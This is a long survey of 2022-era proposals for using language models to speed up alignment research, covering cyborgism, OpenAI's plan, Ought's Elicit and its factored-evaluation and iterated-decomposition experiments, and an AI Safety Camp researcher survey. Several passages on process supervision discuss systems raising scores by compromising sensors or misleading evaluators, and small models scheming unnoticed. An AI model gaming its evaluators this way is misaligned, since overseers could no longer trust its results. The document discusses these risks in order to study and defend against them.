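# Cyborgism and other proposals for speeding up alignment research with humans and language models, 2022 to 2026

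## The choice between assisting researchers and replacing them

Cyborgism is a February 2023 proposal to speed up AI safety research by joining a human researcher to a language model, with only the human providing direction. Several groups had related plans at the time. Ought, a non-profit machine learning lab, was building Elicit, an assistant that carries out a literature review as a series of small language-model steps. A group around AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out safety projects, was working on tools for researchers under the heading "accelerating alignment". OpenAI planned to train systems that would do most of the research themselves. All of these groups thought language models could help, but they disagreed about how much of the thinking a person should hand over.

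### Alignment research in 2022

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. In 2022, much of it consisted of long conceptual essays that researchers posted on the Alignment Forum and its parent site LessWrong and argued about in the comments. The field lacked agreed concepts, and some people thought this was the first thing to fix. *AI Risk Intro 2*, a primer for newcomers, describes this as "deconfusion" work. Its premise is that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence, values or optimisers are, so results that rest on those notions are not yet reliable. Other researchers did mathematics, for instance on idealised agents that reason about themselves. Others ran experiments on neural networks to find out what goes on inside them (interpretability) or to test ways of training them.

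Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. How closely it resembles alignment research depends on the kind of alignment research. *Cyborgism*, the post that set out the cyborgism agenda, describes capabilities research as empirical, with quick feedback and much trial and error, and alignment research, except for interpretability, as wordier and more philosophical. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same things as machine learning researchers generally, in a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*. Both descriptions seem right about the kind of alignment research they cover, but someone who holds the first will find it much easier to imagine a tool that helps alignment researchers and hardly anyone else.

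*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence may surpass people at many important tasks within the coming decades, and that without substantial preventive work it would likely pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. On this view, speeding up alignment research is urgent because only work finished before such systems arrive counts. In a simplified model, they arrive once capabilities researchers have completed a fixed amount of work. A tool that multiplies the pace of alignment research by *a* and the pace of capabilities research by *c* then multiplies the alignment research finished in time by *a/c*. If *a* and *c* are equal, that amount doesn't change. Differential acceleration means making *a* greater than *c*. The real relation is looser because chips and money also affect the pace of research.

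### Predicting text and pursuing goals

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, works by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next; a program draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

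P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because a language model generates text by random sampling, one opening can lead to many different documents. A base model is a model trained only to predict text, without later tuning to follow instructions.

A base model's training does not favour helpful answers. A document that opens with a question can continue in many ways, and few of them give the best possible answer. In an invented example, the prompt is "Why do language models make up references?" A base model might continue, "And why does hardly anyone check? Those were the questions before Thursday's panel", as if the prompt opened a news story. It might instead add five more questions, as in an exam paper. A tuned model would more likely reply that language models learn which words tend to follow which, and that a false citation can be as probable, word by word, as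 a true one.

OpenAI tuned its models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then shifts the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. When OpenAI announced the resulting models, InstructGPT, in January 2022, it presented them as progress on the alignment problem, as Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT to a base model a hundred times larger, and that the tuning used less than 2 per cent of the computing that went into training GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. The tuned models still sometimes failed to follow simple instructions or produced falsehoods. Some customers also found them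 significantly less creative than the base models, which OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks. OpenAI listed this as one flaw among several, but it was close to the main point for the proponents of cyborgism, who wanted the base models' variety.

An autonomous agent is an AI system that can be well described as having goals and choosing actions to reach them with little human help. If it meets an obstacle, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. By contrast, changing a few words of a base model's prompt may send its text in a different direction, and the model has no preference for returning to the original one. The pseudonymous researcher janus, who wrote part of *Cyborgism*, called such predictive models simulators because they can continue any kind of text or character without having goals of their own.

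### GPT-3 as a research aid

In 2022 a researcher could use GPT-3 to summarise a passage, sort abstracts by topic, turn an outline into a rough draft or suggest names for a half-formed idea. Ought had built Elicit by connecting separate language-model tasks for search, summarisation and classification, and about 1,500 people were using it each month.

Models did badly at longer work, which *Cyborgism* attributes to the way they predict text. The prompt had to contain everything the model needed to take into account, even the current date, and the original GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, less than most research papers. The model also based its predictions on its own earlier output, so a mistake early in an answer made the text resemble writing that contains mistakes, and more of them became likely. Over several pages, it became incoherent or got stuck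 repeating itself.

janus worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months, using it to explore framings, draft forum posts and generate criticism in the voices of imagined researchers. janus nevertheless reported that the model was too weak to be a great direct help with alignment research, and was not yet much use for formalizing ideas. As an enthusiast, janus had every reason to claim more, so the admission deserves some weight. The indirect benefit janus did claim, a better sense of how such models behave, is harder to assess because nobody measured it. OpenAI similarly judged that its models were not yet capable enough to serve as alignment research assistants. Most of the 2022 proposals were preparations for models one or two generations later.

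### How much to hand over

One can rank the options by how much the researcher delegates. A search tool returns papers and leaves the reading and thinking to the person. An assistant summarises, drafts or criticises on request. The researcher can also delegate a specific subtask, such as extracting the sample size from each of fifty papers, and look at the result. An autonomous AI researcher chooses the questions, or at least the methods, does the work and reports back.

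In a human-in-the-loop system, a person makes or approves choices during the work, not only at the end. An autonomous AI researcher does not qualify, even if a human reviews every report it produces.

OpenAI's plan of August 2022 aimed to automate most alignment research. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. Models would eventually do almost all of the mental work, and OpenAI's researchers would mostly review it. The plan relied on alignment research being much easier to evaluate than to produce, and the three admitted that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use if it was not properly aligned.

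Of the other three groups' proposals, only "Cyborgism" was written in reply to this plan. Ought had already been working for years, and in March 2022 the AI Safety Camp group was already asking researchers what tools they wanted.

Elicit fell between an assistant and a system to which researchers delegate subtasks. Users asked it to review the evidence on a question, and it ran a chain of small tasks designed so that a person could inspect each one. Ought's ambitions went further than its product, and it said its mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". The accelerating-alignment group's plans covered most of the range from assisting researchers to replacing them, since it intended to augment researchers and eventually have models generate alignment research.

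Cyborgism does not fit well on a line from assisting researchers to replacing them. In janus's way of working, the model wrote nearly all of the text, but a person chose the direction at every step. Janus generated several continuations at a time, usually of no more than a paragraph, picked one and went on from there. A model can thus do much of the work while a person steers, and "Cyborgism" is concerned with who steers. It objects to automated research assistants on the grounds that an assistant good enough to replace a person at a task needs much of what an agent needs, including a goal, a long memory and a grasp of the facts. It therefore regards building one as capabilities research.

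### Older versions of the question

The idea that people should steer while computers assist them is about as old as interactive computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He was his only subject, and hoped he was not typical. Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He accepted that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work, and mentioned an estimate that they would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that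 the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Cyborgism is also a plan for an interim period, but its proponents are much more pessimistic about what comes after.

Licklider also described a failed kind of partnership, which he did not count as symbiosis. The designers of some large computer systems of his day had aimed for full automation and fallen short, and the operators stayed on mainly to do what could not feasibly be automated. A laboratory where people only review what the models cannot yet review would be similar.

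Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was more interested in changing the person. He imagined an architect at a screen, with a computer "clerk" that redraws the building as the architect alters it and works out when a window will dazzle drivers on the road. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their tools, language and methods. Cyborgism likewise involves new interfaces and researchers who have practised until they can predict what the model will do. Engelbart planned to go for the quickest gains first and use them to pursue later ones, starting with a system to help computer programmers. He saw this as plainly good, but sixty years later people were worried about tools that made AI programmers faster.

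Whether an AI might have aims of its own was at the centre of a dispute that began in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) compared two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A with the reasons for it and the alternatives, and lets the user decide, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent tool would be far safer than an agent, and that it might help so much in working out how to build a safe agent that earlier theory on the subject would become moot. He was already describing the use of AI for alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity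 Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which treated the tool as a kind of planning oracle, a classification that Karnofsky had tried to avoid.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave a different reply, arguing that people will not stick with tools even if tools are safer. One reason is that human involvement limits speed. If a machine speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p/s*). However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), so a person who accounts for half of the time limits the gain to a factor of two. The other reason is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its data or experiments gets more out of each one than a system that has to take what it is given.

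Gwern's example was chess played by teams that each combined people and computers. At first grandmasters picked the moves and had the computer check them for blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and the human chose among them. From about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and the human's part shrank to preparing openings. Human judgement might last longer in research because research has no final score, but how much longer is unclear. Even while it lasts, the human limits the speed of every human-in-the-loop proposal. "Cyborgism" offered a partial answer, the hope that people and models together could think in ways neither could alone, as well as produce more of the usual output per week.

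GPT-3 changed this argument because a base model does not rank actions at all, whereas Karnofsky's tool searched for the best action without taking it. OpenAI and "Cyborgism" agreed that such models were not agents by default. OpenAI saw this as a reason to build automated researchers out of them, while "Cyborgism" argued for leaving them as they were for the same reason. To Gwern, the worry that a tool might contain something like an agent had seemed mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate one.

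Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification, from the second half of the 2010s, deliberately moves from assisting people to replacing them. A person answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the parts to several copies of a weak AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the team's answers quickly and on its own. The person works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Each round begins with a person in charge and ends with a system that can work without one, in the hope that it has kept the person's judgement. That hope depends on errors not accumulating from round to round and on hard questions being divisible into easy ones. The second assumption is known as factored cognition, and Ought set out to test it with people before models were good enough to take their place.

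## Ought and the supervision of reasoning steps, 2018 to January 2023

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person with a computer has 15 minutes to answer a question. Alone, they could answer many questions, but probably not one about a branch of physics they have never heard of. However, they may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are just as capable, have 15 minutes each and report back immediately. Each copy may call on 100 more copies, and so on. Ought wanted to know which questions such a tree of copies could answer when no single copy sees the whole problem.

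The copies stand for AI systems, but at first people would play them. Ought hoped to train models to deliberate, which required records of people deliberating. The only concrete way it knew to get these records was to have people think in small, explicit steps that a model could imitate.

### Experiments with people

Ought (2018) reported in July that it had built two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, for recursively splitting questions into subquestions. By December, Ought (2018) had added a side project, Relay, which dropped the question-and-answer structure to see what strategies people would come up with on their own. In one relay experiment, people collaborated on programming puzzles.

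Ought then turned from producing answers to checking them. If people could reliably check a long argument one step at a time, they could supervise an expert, or a model, whose work they couldn't follow as a whole. Ought (2020) tested this with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim, true or false, with subclaims, and backed each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert picked out quotations that undermined the case. The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. One judge might see a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true. Another would see the main claim with its subclaims, and estimate how likely the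 claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates (a low percentile gives more weight to the doubters) and passed the step if the result was above a chosen threshold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the bare claim couldn't tell true from false, and in a forced choice they got 20 of 51 right. With subclaims and quotations, the judges accepted 11 of the 49 claims, ten of them true. The acceptance rule in effect rejected a claim if the most sceptical judge of any step put that step below 23 per cent, so it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall accuracy was 69 per cent, but Ought had picked the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, and two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent.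 Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment also couldn't establish that trees with subclaims did better than quotations alone, which reached 65 per cent.

Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One claim had a film featuring high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have gathered that they were immature adults, since one of them had finished college. Ought put this as two probabilities, with *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotation and *t* for the full text:

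P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The clues that changed the answer were scattered over a few thousand characters and could not fit in a 200-character rebuttal. Ought expected larger trees to help but had not shown that they would.

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the work as a way to learn whether iterated amplification and related schemes were viable. Wei Dai later commented there that the results were not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

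### From experiments to Elicit

Ought's *AMA*, a public question session from August 2022, gives some of its reasons for building a product. Choosing a task for experiments had turned out to be about as hard as choosing the mechanism to test on it. Ought had considered essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts, but when an experiment failed, it could not tell whether the task was too hard or the method didn't work. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use. A product would supply real tasks and users who cared about good reasoning. Ought also said that its staff liked building things.

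By then a model could take over some of the small steps. Byun and Stuhlmüller of Ought recalled in an essay for the OECD that GPT-3 could translate and answer questions without task-specific training. In April 2022, Elicit was the only project of Ought, a non-profit with eight staff. It is now an independent public benefit corporation, according to Ought's *Elicit* page. Ought (2022) named Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute among its funders, and said they were motivated mainly by making sure that AI goes well for the world.

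Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) explains that Elicit began with literature reviews because researchers most wanted help with them and scholars had already worked out careful procedures for doing them. The workflow joined about ten subtasks. In the version described in Ought's *Elicit* (April 2022), a user asked a question and the program ranked papers by how likely they were to answer it, even if they shared no keywords with it. It then wrote a one-sentence answer from each abstract. Other steps extracted the sample and the outcomes measured, picked out randomised trials, and searched later papers for criticism of the methods. Ought studied how experts worked and built a model task for each part. It did this instead of training one network on pairs of questions and finished reviews, which it thought would produce reviews that merely looked legitimate.

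Ought had a lot of trouble with the one-sentence answers. When prompted with a few examples, GPT-3 often wrote irrelevant sentences and sometimes made up findings that were not in the abstract. Ought called this "capable but unaligned", since GPT-3 was given the whole abstract and could have copied the best sentence. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the task made the answers more relevant but at first made the fabrication worse. Better training examples then reduced the fabrication but did not eliminate it.

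By August 2022, about 10,000 people used Elicit each month, up from 1,500 in April, and users told Ought that it saved them one or two hours a week. These figures are decent evidence that researchers found Elicit useful, but they don't measure whether it improved their research. A randomised trial was still one of Ought's ideas for the future.

It is less clear that Elicit helped alignment research in particular. It worked best on questions of the form "What are the effects of X on Y?", which suit medicine and economics much better than a field that argued largely in conceptual essays. Ought conceded that it was not yet supporting safety researchers very well, though it intended to. Some people worried that Elicit would speed up capabilities research, and Ought replied that a tool useful enough to do so would be correspondingly useful for safety. But helping both equally would not increase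 the amount of alignment research finished in time. Ought also said it would steer the tool towards safety research, which would address this problem, but in 2022 that was still a plan.

### The case for supervising steps

Ought also meant Elicit as a demonstration, hoping that other developers would copy its design out of self-interest. *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (April 2022) gives the reasons for preferring that design. Outcome supervision means adjusting a whole system until its final results score well. Process supervision means splitting the task into steps that people understand and judging each step on how well it does its own job.

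A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how it will change, and one that evaluates it and proposes moves. Training optimises all three together for winning play, so the predicting network need not represent the board in a way a person would recognise. Ought's example of a process-based system is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of earlier successes with similar telescopes, but they expected it to unfold in space because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

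For a question such as whether iron supplements would help or hurt a particular person, Ought sketched this procedure:

1. Settle which supplement and which benefits the question is about, and what would decide the matter.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. For each paper, check that it addresses the question in a similar population, that it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and that the risk of bias is acceptably low.
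4. Throw out papers that fail any check.
5. Summarise what the remaining papers show.
6. If no papers remain, loosen the question and search again.

Ought said this process was far from great, but a reader can ask whether each step is the right thing to do and whether the program did it. They couldn't do this if they saw only a fluent final paragraph about iron.

Ought argued for supervising reasoning steps because the results of some tasks arrive too late to train on, or never arrive. Nobody can train a forecaster on the consequences of a vaccine in thirty years, or wait to see which piece of alignment theory prevented a disaster. Results come quickly when the task is to keep people watching videos or to persuade them in a short conversation, so outcome supervision will make AI good at those things first. If developers could break the slow tasks into short ones and collect human examples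 and feedback for each, AI would also get better at forecasting, policy and alignment research. Ought called this a matter of differential capabilities. It described reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem to solve. Literature review had a tested procedure to borrow, but alignment theorists in 2022 were still arguing over what their basic concepts meant.

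Ought's next reason for process supervision applied to tasks whose results can be scored. A score reflects how good the result seems to the person or instrument scoring it. As systems get more capable, some will find it easier to raise the score by compromising a sensor or misleading an evaluator than by doing the work. Under process supervision they have less to gain from this, because no step is trained on the final score.

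Ought then moved to what it called safety by construction, in which people can trust a system because they understand the role of every component and have reasons to think that each one fills its role. Programmers trust an algorithm in the same way after reading it line by line. Ought did not expect to reach this ideal, because outcome supervision shapes the inside of any neural network to some extent, and it doubted that it could avoid end-to-end training entirely. It still thought that less end-to-end training was better, because a small model with little memory has less room to hide knowledge from its users.

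A questioner in the August session doubted both halves of this, suggesting that the small models might be misaligned and that the assembled system might be extremely effective at something nobody intended. Ought answered that small models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and easier to inspect, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect feedback and probe for failures. It declined to argue that Elicit was safe because it only gave advice, since it saw little difference between advising and acting for a sufficiently general AI. On that point it sided with Karnofsky's critics. Ought's answer addressed the worry about the small models better than the worry about the assembled system, which remained.

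Finally, Ought argued that either approach tends to persist once established. Engineers who start with a meaningful set of steps can always raise some overall score by training the steps together, but the steps then lose their separate meanings and are hard to recover. To show how process supervision might also persist, Ought imagined an advanced system in which one part proposes changing the system's own weights to improve results, and another rejects the proposal because every component must keep a role that makes sense by itself. Ought admitted that process supervision's tendency to persist was the weaker of the two. A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked why anyone maintaining such a system would impose that rule, given the pressure to optimise for results. The commenter thought modular systems had a better chance for economic reasons, because a company could train a general vision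 component once and reuse it in many robots. That seems more plausible than a system that rejects changes to itself, though it would favour reusable parts whether or not people understood them.

### Iterated decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described the practical method Ought used to find good reasoning steps for Elicit. A developer starts with the smallest split that a model can handle, such as finding the relevant section of a paper and then answering from it. The developer runs this program on papers for which people have already written correct answers, and scores the results. For each wrong answer, the developer looks through the steps' inputs and outputs to find the step that failed. The developer may then split that step further, give it more text, ask the model to reason before answering, or reword the prompt. The developer repeats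 this cycle until the results are good or the time and money run out.

Finding the failed step is tedious when a program calls a model hundreds or thousands of times. Ought therefore built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a kind of debugger for such programs. It records the prompt, the model's reply and the values passed along in every call, and displays the calls as a tree that the developer can open branch by branch. A table gathers all the calls to one kind of step, so the developer can see whether an error is a one-off. ICE also shows the exact prompt for each call, with the text that the program inserted in colour.

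One task was to determine whether a clinical trial had used a placebo, and if so what it was. Reviewers need this to judge how far patients' expectations could have biased the result. Elicit's existing program used a ranking model called monoT5 to pick the paragraph most relevant to the question, and then text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, answered from that paragraph alone. On a test set that the developers had set aside while refining the program, it correctly determined whether a placebo was used in 34 of 48 trials.

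In all 14 errors, the trial had a placebo but the program missed it, because the ranking step had not found the paragraph that showed this most clearly. In ten cases the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and in the other four it only mentioned one, so the second step had little chance of answering correctly. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, for example, the ranking step chose a passage comparing the results of the vitamin and placebo groups rather than the description of the placebo, which was dextrose in water.

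Reppert and colleagues replaced the failing search with two methods modelled on how they read papers themselves. The first was a sequence of questions about what groups the trial had, what each group received, whether any of them looked like a placebo group, and whether the participants could tell which group they were in. The second checked whether each paragraph in the paper showed that there was a placebo, then combined the answers. The program merged the two results and now got 47 of the 48 trials right.

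In one run, on a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, the model followed two lines of inquiry. In the first, it correctly identified an azithromycin group and a placebo group and noted that the placebo came in an identical bottle. It then answered that participants could tell which group they were in, so this line returned "unclear". In the second, it found the paragraph describing the placebo and answered correctly, which decided the final result. The developers saw the same pattern repeatedly when they examined runs in ICE. They concluded that nearly all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph, and almost none from the part that most resembled careful human reasoning.

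This is good evidence that ICE is useful, since nobody could have learned it from the final scores. It is weaker evidence for safety by construction. The question about whether participants could tell their groups apart has a clear role, and a person inspecting the design would have approved of it, but the model kept answering it incorrectly.

To describe the placebo, the program compared paragraphs two at a time to find the most relevant ones, then answered from several of them together. Correct descriptions rose from 5 of 20 (25 per cent) to 13 of 20 (65 per cent). A program that looked for words like "placebo" and "open-label", with no language model, did nearly as well as the final version at detecting a placebo, scoring 94 per cent, but got only 10 per cent of the descriptions right. The final version's advantage was therefore mainly in describing the placebo, the harder half of the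 task.

### Adherence and papers on language processing

Another task was to report how many participants in each group of a trial had stuck to the treatment. Authors phrase this in many ways, and in 79 of the 135 test cases the paper didn't provide the information. Elicit's program scored 53 per cent, while a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59 per cent. Reppert and colleagues called Elicit's result a reasonably strong baseline.

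Most errors again came from failing to find the right paragraph. Of 64 wrong answers, 51 were wrong in stating that the paper lacked the information, and in all 51 cases the ranking step had passed on a paragraph that did not contain it. When the developers supplied the right passages by hand, accuracy rose to 77 per cent.

For this they found a neat solution. They showed text-davinci-002 each paragraph with the question, and measured how probable it found the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of that sentence, the score is

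exp( (1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where each probability also depends on the question and the paragraph. This is the average probability per token, in the geometric sense. A low score means that the model finds it implausible that the paragraph is silent on the question, so the program keeps that paragraph. The share of relevant paragraphs that the search found rose from 9 to 76 per cent, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61 per cent. Some of the remaining answers were too vague. The model might write that compliance was good and leave out the figures that the paper gave. Adding a few worked examples by experts to the prompt showed the model how much detail to include, and brought accuracy to 70 per cent.

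The developers then applied the same method to questions about papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that studies text and speech. The questions came from QASPER, a public collection with answers written by practitioners in the field. The developers changed only the program's worked examples, and its accuracy on a sample of 100 questions rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

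| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's existing program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Did participants adhere to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

All the programs in the table used text-davinci-002 to write their answers, so the gains came from the arrangement of the steps and the prompts. The QASPER result is the most convincing because it came from a different field and the developers had not designed the method around it. The result for placebo descriptions rests on only 20 cases. The adherence figure is also less certain than Ought's significance test suggests, because the test treated answers as independent even though several can come from one paper. Ought had also tried five other variants on the same 135 answers, so the best one may have scored highest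 partly by chance, although the runner-up was nine points behind.

### Known answers and correct steps

Ought's case for process supervision rests on tasks for which nobody has the answers, but in these experiments the developers had every answer. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they "always have access to the correct answer". Hired workers and Ought staff had prepared the answers for the medical papers, and QASPER already included answers.

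The developers relied heavily on having correct answers to check against. They used wrong final results to choose which runs to open in ICE, and kept the changes that improved the score. A developer refining a program for alignment research would have no such list of failures. They would have to find bad steps by reading them, among perhaps thousands that look fine, and rely on their own judgement to decide whether a new step was an improvement. On the placebo task, such judgement favoured the line of inquiry that turned out not to help. In a sense the developers were themselves optimising for outcomes, slowly and by hand, but unlike in ordinary end-to-end training, a person could read every change they made.

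The experiments may be useful as practice, since developers could refine a method on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. The QASPER result suggests that methods can transfer to some extent. But looking up a fact in a computer science paper is similar to looking one up in a medical paper, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work for judging a new argument about AI.

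A series of mostly reliable steps can still produce a wrong answer. If a task needs *n* steps, each step is right with probability *q*, and errors are independent, then all of them are right with probability qⁿ. At 95 per cent per step, that is about 60 per cent for ten steps and less than 1 per cent for a hundred. Real programs can do better by adding checks, which Ought planned to do. In an experiment by the research group EleutherAI, for example, GPT-3 solved nested arithmetic problems much more accurately in steps than directly at every depth, but its accuracy still fell as the nesting deepened. At one level of nesting, it got 66 per cent right in steps and 15 per cent directly. At three levels, it got 17 per cent right in steps and under 2 per cent directly.

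Errors in single steps are easier to deal with, because someone can find them. Reasoning can also fail when every step is correct. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, in which a language model that had answered all of a question's subquestions correctly still got the full question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. People make this mistake too. In the film-review experiment, an expert claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the film criticised Chinese communism and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. Judges accepted the conclusion, but the reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims addressed that difference. Ought noted that the second expert couldn't expose the gap either,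 because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that something was missing.

Combining the parts is also a step that someone can supervise, but it requires the widest view, so splitting up the work helps with it least. For alignment research, this may matter more than how errors accumulate across steps, since a long conceptual argument can fail because of one unstated assumption even if each paragraph reads well.

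The method also gave the person who used Elicit little control over the reasoning. In these experiments, the developer supervised the reasoning by working on the program before any user saw it. Users could look at the passages behind an answer and mark the answer as wrong, but they did not approve each step as the program ran. Ought planned to let them adjust the search procedure themselves. It also expected models eventually to design the steps, diagnose errors and fix them. Reppert and colleagues hoped that people would still be able, in principle, to understand how a model had solved a task. That ability is a much weaker safeguard than having a person choose every step, as the cyborgism proposal asked a month later.

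### Competing with end-to-end training

Ought conceded that, on any single measure, a system trained end to end would nearly always outperform one trained with process supervision. Computer vision and language processing had both begun with structured systems, but end-to-end networks had replaced them and performed much better. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for training on results than for collecting feedback on steps. In 2022 process supervision was ahead only because models were too weak to do complicated tasks in one go. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without infrastructure to support process supervision, outcome-based training would eventually "crush" it on performance.

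The developers' own results fit that expectation rather well. They wrote that the new steps helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long papers. Text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens across prompt and answer combined. In one comparison, the developers put as much of each paper as would fit into a single prompt and asked about the placebo directly. The model got 69 per cent of the classifications and 30 per cent of the descriptions right. A model able to read the whole paper might have closed much of the gap without decomposition. None of the experiments included a system trained end to end for the whole task, so they do not show how Ought's method would have compared with that approach, its main rival.

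Another disadvantage of supervising reasoning steps was the extra work. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman, Kumar and colleagues, compared giving a model feedback on its final answer with giving it feedback on the individual steps of its solution. According to Reppert and colleagues, feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but it required more labelling. In mathematics, where final answers are easy to check, a developer who cares mainly about answers has little reason to do the extra labelling, and developers did later train reasoning models largely on outcomes. The comparison would look different for a task whose final answer nobody can check, but the two methods are also hardest to compare on such tasks.

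Ought replied that the know-how had to exist before anyone needed it, because it could not be developed in a hurry. If early advanced systems caused trouble, Ought argued, people would probably see that supervising the process was better, and they would switch for the most important uses, provided that someone had already made process-based systems good enough to be a realistic option. On this view, Elicit only had to maintain a workable alternative to end-to-end systems, not outperform them in general. It would be enough if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the economy.

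This is a reasonable case for a team of eight or ten people to work on the problem, but it depends on developers noticing when outcome supervision fails. Ought's own objection to outcome supervision was that a capable system could learn to look good while doing badly. A developer with such a system would see high scores and no reason to switch.

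## Tools built for alignment researchers, 2022

Ought acknowledged in 2022 that Elicit was not yet supporting safety researchers very well. That spring, a team at AI Safety Camp set out to build a suite of language-model tools specifically for them. Its members were Jan Kirchner, Jacques Thibodeau, Logan Smith (who also writes as Logan Riggs) and janus. They began by asking researchers how they worked. The camp was aimed at newcomers, and *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 now open* invited people who might not yet know the field well enough to choose their own research problems, though that may not have described this team.

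The team said its motivation was similar to Ought's, but its tools would involve the person more and would be tailored to alignment research. It suggested a tool to summarize existing research, another to expand a rough outline into a full draft of a forum post, and a brainstorming aid to propose counterexamples, arguments and new directions. The brainstorming aid would keep the person more involved than Elicit did. The outline expander seems to do the opposite, since it would hand the writing to the model, and several researchers told the team that writing was how they found out whether an idea worked.

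The team eventually hoped for much more powerful systems. It mentioned oracles, which only answer questions, and "microscope AI", where people study what a model has learned instead of having it act. It also wanted AI to generate alignment research, so keeping a human in the loop was more characteristic of its first tools than of its long-term aim.

### A survey of 22 researchers

The team opened its survey on 22 March 2022. Thibodeau posted the results on 19 December under his forum name, jacquesthibs, as *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (2022). The survey received 22 responses, some of them incomplete. About half the respondents published mainly on the Alignment Forum.

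The respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but individual answers varied a lot. One person spent 60 per cent of their time thinking alone. Another spent 45 per cent writing and editing posts, and worked out ideas during much of that time. An interpretability researcher spent 70 to 75 per cent of their interpretability time coding and debugging. These figures are the respondents' own estimates, whereas Licklider logged his hours.

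The time respondents spent on an activity was a poor guide to its value. They most often said their insights came from conversation, ahead of reading and writing. One spent perhaps 5 per cent of their time on it but called it very important, because ideas changed unpredictably as they passed between people. Another spent less than 2 per cent of their time discussing ideas and found it the most valuable thing they did, but lacked the contacts to do more. Someone else said their biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was any good.

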